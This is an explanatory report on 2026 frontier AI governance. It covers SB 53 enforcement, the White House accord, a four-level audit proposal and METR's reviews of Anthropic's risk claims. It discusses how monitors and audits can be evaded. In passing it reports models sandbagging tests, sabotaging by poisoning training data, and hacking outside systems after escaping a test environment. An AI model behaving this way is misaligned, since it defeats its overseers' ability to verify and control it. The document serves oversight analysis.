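California's new AI safety law was about five weeks old when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards in that category against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

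OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked that autonomy. It did not say that it had installed the safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report published with the model had clarified it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

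Who can check the promise depends on which reading is right. If high cyber risk was enough to require the safeguards, OpenAI supplied half of the proof in its own announcement. If the model also had to be autonomous, an outsider needs to measure its autonomy, and OpenAI says it has no definitive way to do so. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because a top-ranked model may still fall short of the framework's standard.

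OpenAI's clarification is also a weak defence if the original text was clear, because publishing an explanation alongside a release does not show that the rule had always meant that. The good-faith exception might protect what OpenAI said about its compliance, but it would not excuse a failure to comply. But if the text was ambiguous, a judge might hesitate to penalize a company for choosing one of two plausible readings. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release.

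The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so nobody outside it could tell whether the state had examined and rejected the complaint, was still working on it or had never opened it. The case California did bring, in November, arose from the Hugging Face attack and concerned OpenAI's assurances about its testing.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan "of your choice" and be honest about it. As with advertising, the threat of a penalty gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A developer that promises four specific safeguards breaks the law if it installs only three, but it could hardly break the law if it had promised only to consider appropriate safeguards.

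### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

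The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most powerful ones. A developer can show that it meets those duties by signing and following a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
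| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Outside evaluation | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach | Required by the code for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
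| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

New York's deadline is shorter than California's usual one, and the state is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. But it requires no more outside testing than California does, and its penalties would not change deterrence much. A repeat offender with a 20% chance of being caught would face an expected penalty of $600,000.

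The EU's maximum penalty for a developer with annual sales of $20 billion is 3% of those sales, or $600 million. At the same 20% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $120 million, 600 times the figure for one violation in California. European regulators have not yet shown how often they will seek fines near that maximum.

The code is also the only one of the three to make outside evaluation the normal practice. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, the EU's term for dangers that could spread widely through society. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. Signatories can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could become important because few organisations can do these evaluations.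 A developer that relies on it must show what it did to find an evaluator.

Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including any available reports by the outside evaluators. Under the code, evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, which comes closer to the non-interference promise that all twelve frameworks lacked. Confidentiality agreements can still limit what evaluators disclose, and the public may see only a summary of the developer's own report. The code also counts a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident, to be reported within five days, even if no one is hurt.

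### The federal government and the state laws

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In December 2025 he signed an executive order meant to protect companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court, but it cannot repeal them. The president needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that.

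A legislative plan from the White House (2026) would override state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted it by July. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal system the same week (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Developers reasonably complain that they must satisfy several states with different definitions and deadlines. A federal law could solve this while keeping the duty to follow a published framework. If it only cancelled the state laws, developers' frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States.

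SB 53 remains in force for now. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that the way California carries it out will affect how the rest of the country and other governments regulate AI. By contrast, at a White House event in September, the vice president praised the Trump administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

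### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

At that event, on 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's new official term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The accord calls on companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) summarises in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

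1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
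4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open turning the measures into law later, but it creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

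The accord goes well beyond what most of the signatories had promised on external audit nine months earlier. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each scored 10% for external audit in the assessment of frameworks, and their leaders have now publicly agreed to it. The companies also acted much faster than a legislature could have. Zuckerberg said the layers of auditing would help build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

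A commentary in Newsweek argued that morality is a poor way to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Newsroom America (2026). Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". On the same day, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed problems, and the accord's internal team would help in such a case only if executives had to act on its warnings.

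The audit requirement is also modestly worded. The outside auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a company intends to scan its test systems for escaped models once a week, and the scan runs every Monday, the auditor can give a favourable report. But a weekly scan could miss an attack as short as the one on Hugging Face, which lasted two and a half days. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings also go to the board rather than the public, and the company decides who qualifies as independent.

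The leaders who signed the accord face no penalty for breaking their promises, unlike chief executives who certify their company's accounts. If a company later tells customers or investors that it has all four layers in place, it will be making a factual claim that is subject to the ordinary laws against deception. If the company copies the four layers into its published safety framework, SB 53 will require it to carry them out. Its directors would then have the auditor's reports on file, and shareholders could use those reports against them if they ignored a warning.

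## A proposal for AI audits with four levels of assurance

An auditor who tests one product for three weeks and an auditor who spends years inside a company could both report that a developer's safeguards work, but their reports would deserve very different amounts of trust. The most detailed plan for telling such audits apart is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, eight months before the White House accord. It defines an audit as an outsider checking whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and judging the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep access to information the public cannot see, so a test that anyone could run from a customer account does not count as an audit.

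The plan applies to developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It mostly excludes models whose weights anyone can download. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain work if the plan were adopted, so there is reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend. There is less reason to doubt their account of what each kind of audit would miss, because describing those gaps does little to promote audits.

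### Four kinds of risk, and the company as a whole

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk, and compare them with what existing rules cover.

| Risk | Example | California's and New York's laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack | Partly covered | Covered |
| Unintended behaviour | A model permanently deletes important files | Partly covered | Covered |
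| Information security | A thief copies the model's weights or users' data | Covered | Covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Not covered | Partly covered |

They tested the list against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. It deliberately leaves out gradual changes in society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

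An audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead people about the company. A developer usually runs many versions of its models, and an auditor may see only the best-behaved one. Staff can change a filter or connect a model to a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for instance when software combines many small requests that each look harmless. A company that guards its public product well may still protect its model weights badly, and a thief who stole them could run the model without any safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment at OpenAI, which an audit limited to the company's products would not have covered.

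The plan therefore has auditors study the whole company: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Computing power that the company cannot account for might have been used for an undeclared model. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps an auditor decide how far to rely on it.

### One claim at four levels

The plan's AI Assurance Levels measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the company. For example, an auditor could report with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

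| Level of assurance | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with prompt investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with prompt investment |

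Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons.

At level 1, the auditor sends requests to several versions of the model, reads its written reasoning, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company also supplies an overview of its safeguards and lets the auditor interview key staff. The auditor could ask its own unpublished questions with the filters off, to see what dangerous information the model can provide, and then with them on, to see what they fail to block. It might report that it found no reliable way to get help with a biological weapon in three weeks. But it would have to trust the company that customers get the same filters and that no riskier version exists.

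The short time also limits what the tests can show. If the filters blocked all of 1,000 random requests from a large pool, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who made 500 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of getting at least one answer. A skilled attacker would also not choose requests at random.

At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reads the developer's full safety case, samples its training and testing logs, and interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. It repeats some of the developer's tests and looks for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. It also compares a statistical "fingerprint" of the model it tested with that of the model customers use. The auditor could discover that the developer had run its biological weapons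 test ten times and reported the best result, or that a manager had skipped a required check before release. But it assumes that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. If the developer had quietly given a drug company a version without the filters, a level 2 audit could miss it.

At level 3, auditors have unrestricted access. They can examine the weights, the training data and any decision, interview anyone relevant, and follow internal messages about safety. They watch training runs and releases as they happen and account for the computing power used. They would very probably find the drug company's version, and automatic monitoring should alert them if someone later loosened the filters. Their conclusion would still depend on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Several people working together, or someone who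 had tampered with the chips, might fool them.

Level 4 is designed to catch a company that is rich, determined and trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites at short notice. Chips provide signed evidence of what they are running, and auditors take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing. These measures should expose even a small secret copy of the model with its filters removed. Brundage and colleagues think that checks this strict may be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The checks would remove most doubts about the developer's honesty, but could not rule out a way past the filters that no tester had imagined.

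### Why start with the first two levels

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because evaluators can already carry out audits at that level. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first examples. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, since those companies meet new dangers first and outsiders have more reason to doubt their unsupported claims. For illustration, they suggest that a developer could count as "leading" if, in the past year, it built a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. The price should not stop such companies, since a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year.

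Access may be harder to obtain than money. METR and Redwood Research had far less access at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack than level 2 requires, though they were investigating one incident rather than conducting an audit.

At the top two levels, auditors have the harder task of proving that nothing is missing. One employee can switch off a safety feature with a small change, or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The auditor's conclusion also has to stay true from day to day, so a single thorough inspection is not enough. The records that would prove a company honest are often the ones it most needs to keep secret. One possible answer is to run tests inside sealed hardware that hides the auditor's questions from the developer and the developer's model from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that were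 not in commercial use.

There are also too few auditors. In early 2026, probably only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI outside the companies developing it. They could not have audited every developer at the higher levels even if the technology had been ready.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Under the plan, a lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company being audited, and other members of the team would have to disclose theirs. A stricter rule might exclude too many people, because many AI experts own shares in developers. Audit firms would also keep auditing separate from consulting, which Arthur Andersen did not do at Enron.

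It would be harder to stop an audit firm from depending on one client. Other fields typically limit the fees from any one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, although firms could also reduce each client's share by doing other kinds of work.

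Auditors would depend less on the companies they audit if someone else paid their fees. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or the businesses that use the models. The plan does not recommend one of these over the others because there is little evidence on which works best, though a central fund was part of the successful reform in Gujarat. It calls for progress by the end of 2026. For level 3, it requires someone other than the audited company to pay.

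Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor, or to ask a strict one to examine very little. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a first standard, AEF-1, under which evaluators disclose their financial ties, the scope of their work, and any limits on what they could see or publish. The proposal would also let auditors widen an investigation if they found something worrying. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

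The proposed PCAOB-style inspector of auditors would enforce these rules and could fine auditors who broke them. Giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the two conclusions could help detect leniency. To protect the inspector from political pressure, several governments could share the power to appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. No such body exists yet, so Brundage and colleagues want companies, investors, insurers and charities to pay for public reports on the quality of audits in the meantime.

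### Lawsuits against auditors, and a role for insurers

An AI auditor is usually much smaller than the company it audits. If a critical report lowered a developer's share price, the developer might sue, and the legal costs alone could ruin the auditor. Auditors may therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking. The plan would give a limited legal protection, or "safe harbor", to auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Developers could provide some of this protection immediately by promising not to sue people who test their models responsibly and not to close their accounts.

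Accountants have a reason to be careful because investors can sue them. Too much protection from lawsuits would remove that reason for AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. They are also wary of laws that would protect a developer from lawsuits because it had submitted to a shallow audit.

Insurers have an interest in accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. An insurer could charge a developer less if an audit went well, and the premium would give the public a rough measure of the danger. But some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. Under the plan, governments would decide quickly whether to allow these exclusions, and would require developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

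Insurance would work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and thinks there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that would use up the whole policy. Its expected payout is $5 million a year, whether the accident would do $500 million or $500 billion of damage. The premium would therefore be a poor measure of how large a catastrophe could be, and the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for an audit of risks beyond the policy's limit. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing it.

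### Audit results that expire

An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days if the developer changes the model or its filters, and an audit that takes several months may describe a model that customers are about to stop using.

Under the plan, auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as how the board makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behavior for changes. Each certificate would state the model version and safety settings it covered, and would lapse automatically after an important change. Auditors and developers have not agreed on how large a change must be to void a certificate. Certificates would lapse constantly if every adjustment counted, but a developer could weaken a filter and keep its certificate if only new models counted.

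### What developers have accepted

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, gives outsiders a more limited role. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The report supports outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to a company's internal work. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test a model by their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. For example, outsiders reviewing a test about biological weapons might find that it measured general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon.

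The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should get only the information they need, and that developers should protect their training data and model weights. Developers have good reason to worry about theft, but an auditor at level 3 needs to see both. The Forum also allows sufficiently independent employees to do some of the open-ended testing, whereas Brundage and colleagues do not think a company's own staff are independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. The Forum was describing its members' current practices and left broader auditing out of its report, so the two documents are not direct alternatives.

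In early December 2026, the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so some auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to check against.

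A month earlier, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had pointed out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation. Her criticism is still sound, because a developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. The assurance levels would partly address this problem if each company had to say which level its auditor had reached, but the December commitments, as Stan reports them, do not mention a level.

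### Formality and false comfort

Audits could become a formality. If every auditor used the same 500 questions about biological weapons, a developer could train its filters to block those questions and little else. Brundage and colleagues would keep test questions private and have developers promise not to train on them. Auditors could also plant distinctive text among the questions to check later whether a model had learned them. Because standards bodies often take years to revise their rules and AI models change in months, the plan would fix the goals of an audit but let auditors adapt their methods. That freedom would help a good auditor, but an auditor could also use it to please its client, so much depends on an inspector to check the auditors, and nobody has created one yet.

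Even an honest audit can falsely reassure people who think it was more thorough than it was. Take the earlier invented example, in which 70 of every 100 systems are safe. Suppose a cheap audit approves 95% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, while a thorough audit approves 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. About 15% of the systems that pass the cheap audit are unsafe, compared with about 4% of those that pass the thorough one. A customer who mistakes the cheap audit for the thorough one underestimates the chance that an approved system is unsafe by a factor of more than three.

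Under the plan, the company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. The summary would state the level of assurance and what the auditor had examined. A careful buyer who read it could avoid the mistake, but many customers will see only an advertisement that calls the model "independently audited".

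## METR's checks of Anthropic's claims about AI-driven research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit whose staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026, has also spent about a year checking what the company writes about the risks of its models. Several of these checks concern how much AI is speeding up AI research. If each model helps build a stronger successor, a developer may have less time between models to find problems in each one. Customers can't measure this speed-up from a product because it depends on work inside the company and on models it has not released.

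### From agreement to criticism

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning the training data of future models. The report rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 as very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the review, METR's staff read the unredacted report and an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report.

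Anthropic fixed many faults before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. METR considered the redactions in the public report small and justified, because the redacted details about training methods could have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's next risk report, from February 2026. One section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6. In May, METR responded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

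Many of the problems were in the survey, including its sample size. If ten randomly chosen researchers were surveyed and none thought a model could replace a colleague, as many as 26% of all the company's researchers could still think so, at 95% confidence. METR also wanted more finely graded answers. A yes-or-no question about replacing a researcher, for example, can't distinguish a model that saves an hour a week from one that halves the length of a project. METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, and found that the company had counted one missing response as a negative one, which matters more when there are few responses.

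People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed, while the median estimates of how much it had raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even these figures. Employees' estimates of their own speedup are therefore poor evidence of how much faster the company is making progress.

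Another gap in the argument was that Anthropic focused on whether a model could fully automate research, when a model could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it could do the whole job. The section also relied heavily on non-public evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

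METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6 rather than on Anthropic's argument. METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. Without this later evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

METR published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised people to read the original. Readers could therefore see how an outside reviewer had judged the report before Anthropic corrected it.

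### Eleven weeks of inside access

METR's largest check of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens to run AI models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

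Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had better access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked from Anthropic's records and interviews instead. The check therefore probably fell short of the second of the four proposed assurance levels, at which auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves.

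METR published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. METR is much less certain how far the gains carry over to open-ended work.

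The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025. If it had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, a ratio of 1.9 between the new rate and the old would mean it was now rising by 19 points a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
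|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from changing the assumptions, especially about how task difficulty is distributed. The same scores represent modest progress if the tasks that models have recently learned to do are only slightly harder than earlier ones, but a large advance if they are much harder. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

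METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic had also gone through a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. Its models now score so highly on many benchmarks that those benchmarks can measure little further improvement.

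Inside access changed METR's estimate because METR could include models that Anthropic had never released, dating each one from the day most employees could use it. These newer models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make a lasting change in pace more likely.

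### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.

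Some interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that setting up an experiment to test a single idea could once take up to two days, so some experiments never happened, and that people now tried far more ideas. AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life".

In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. Suppose a researcher spends five days writing the code for an experiment and five days waiting for it to run. Making the coding 12 times faster cuts the total from ten days to about 5.4, so the researcher finishes experiments less than twice as fast.

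### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic had already written in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers from this version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

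The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false on the company's own figures. But it left out how close that estimate was to two, since a speed-up of 1.2 would also have been "not yet" a factor of two. It also left out how unsure the company was. If Anthropic had thought there was a 60% chance that the true figure was lower than its estimate, the chance that the true figure was above two would have been a little under 40%, which few people would have guessed from the public wording.

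METR's finding that progress had doubled does not disprove the August statement either. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what the pace would have been without AI, whereas METR compared the pace of improvement with an earlier pace, whatever the cause. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The multiple would be somewhat larger if AI was already helping in the earlier period. METR's assessment also describes October, when Anthropic had newer models.

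### Low risk, but perhaps past a warning threshold

On the same day as the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

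These two judgements are compatible. Companies set early warning thresholds to notice a danger while there is time to prepare, so a company can cross one when the risk is still low. A mistake about the threshold could matter, though, because a safety framework may require extra precautions once the company crosses it, and California now requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. After reading her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, she thought that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". This was her own view, as METR formally found only that a crossing was plausible for the July models.

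### Access and control over the text

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, Syzov (2026) reported on InternetUA. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR may publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

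Anthropic can redact information from what METR publishes. Under the October terms, it can do so only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Companies have had different amounts of control over METR's other work in 2026.

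| METR's work | Published | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four developers | May | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but not edit the report |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final wording |
| Assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic | November | Redact any non-public information |

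METR (2026) disclosed Anthropic's role in a note at the top of the Mythos 5.1 summary. A reader who saw only the words "independent evaluation" would not have known that Anthropic had been able to edit the text.

The autumn assessment began before Anthropic announced the October terms, and Anthropic had much broader power to redact it than under those terms. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

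### What Anthropic removed

METR used that right in the opening paragraph of its assessment. It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods that get more out of the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted material.

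Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This argument has some force, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, and publishing a guide to faster research would speed it up. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more for any particular redaction. METR had endorsed the small redactions in the 2025 report. This time it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and wrote that readers had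 to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The loss is greater because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. Another competent evaluator might have read the same documents and settled on an estimate of 1.4 instead of 2. The public figures are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, so readers can't use them to choose between the two estimates and have to trust METR's skill as well as its honesty.

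A second evaluator with the same access, or a public body that kept the evidence confidential, could test METR's interpretation without publishing anything that would help a competitor. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see the full assessment.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, naming METR as an example, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Within days, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not meaningfully independent, had too few staff, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges wrote that offering METR as a meaningful check was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight.

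Gyges based the first charge on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail a similar test.

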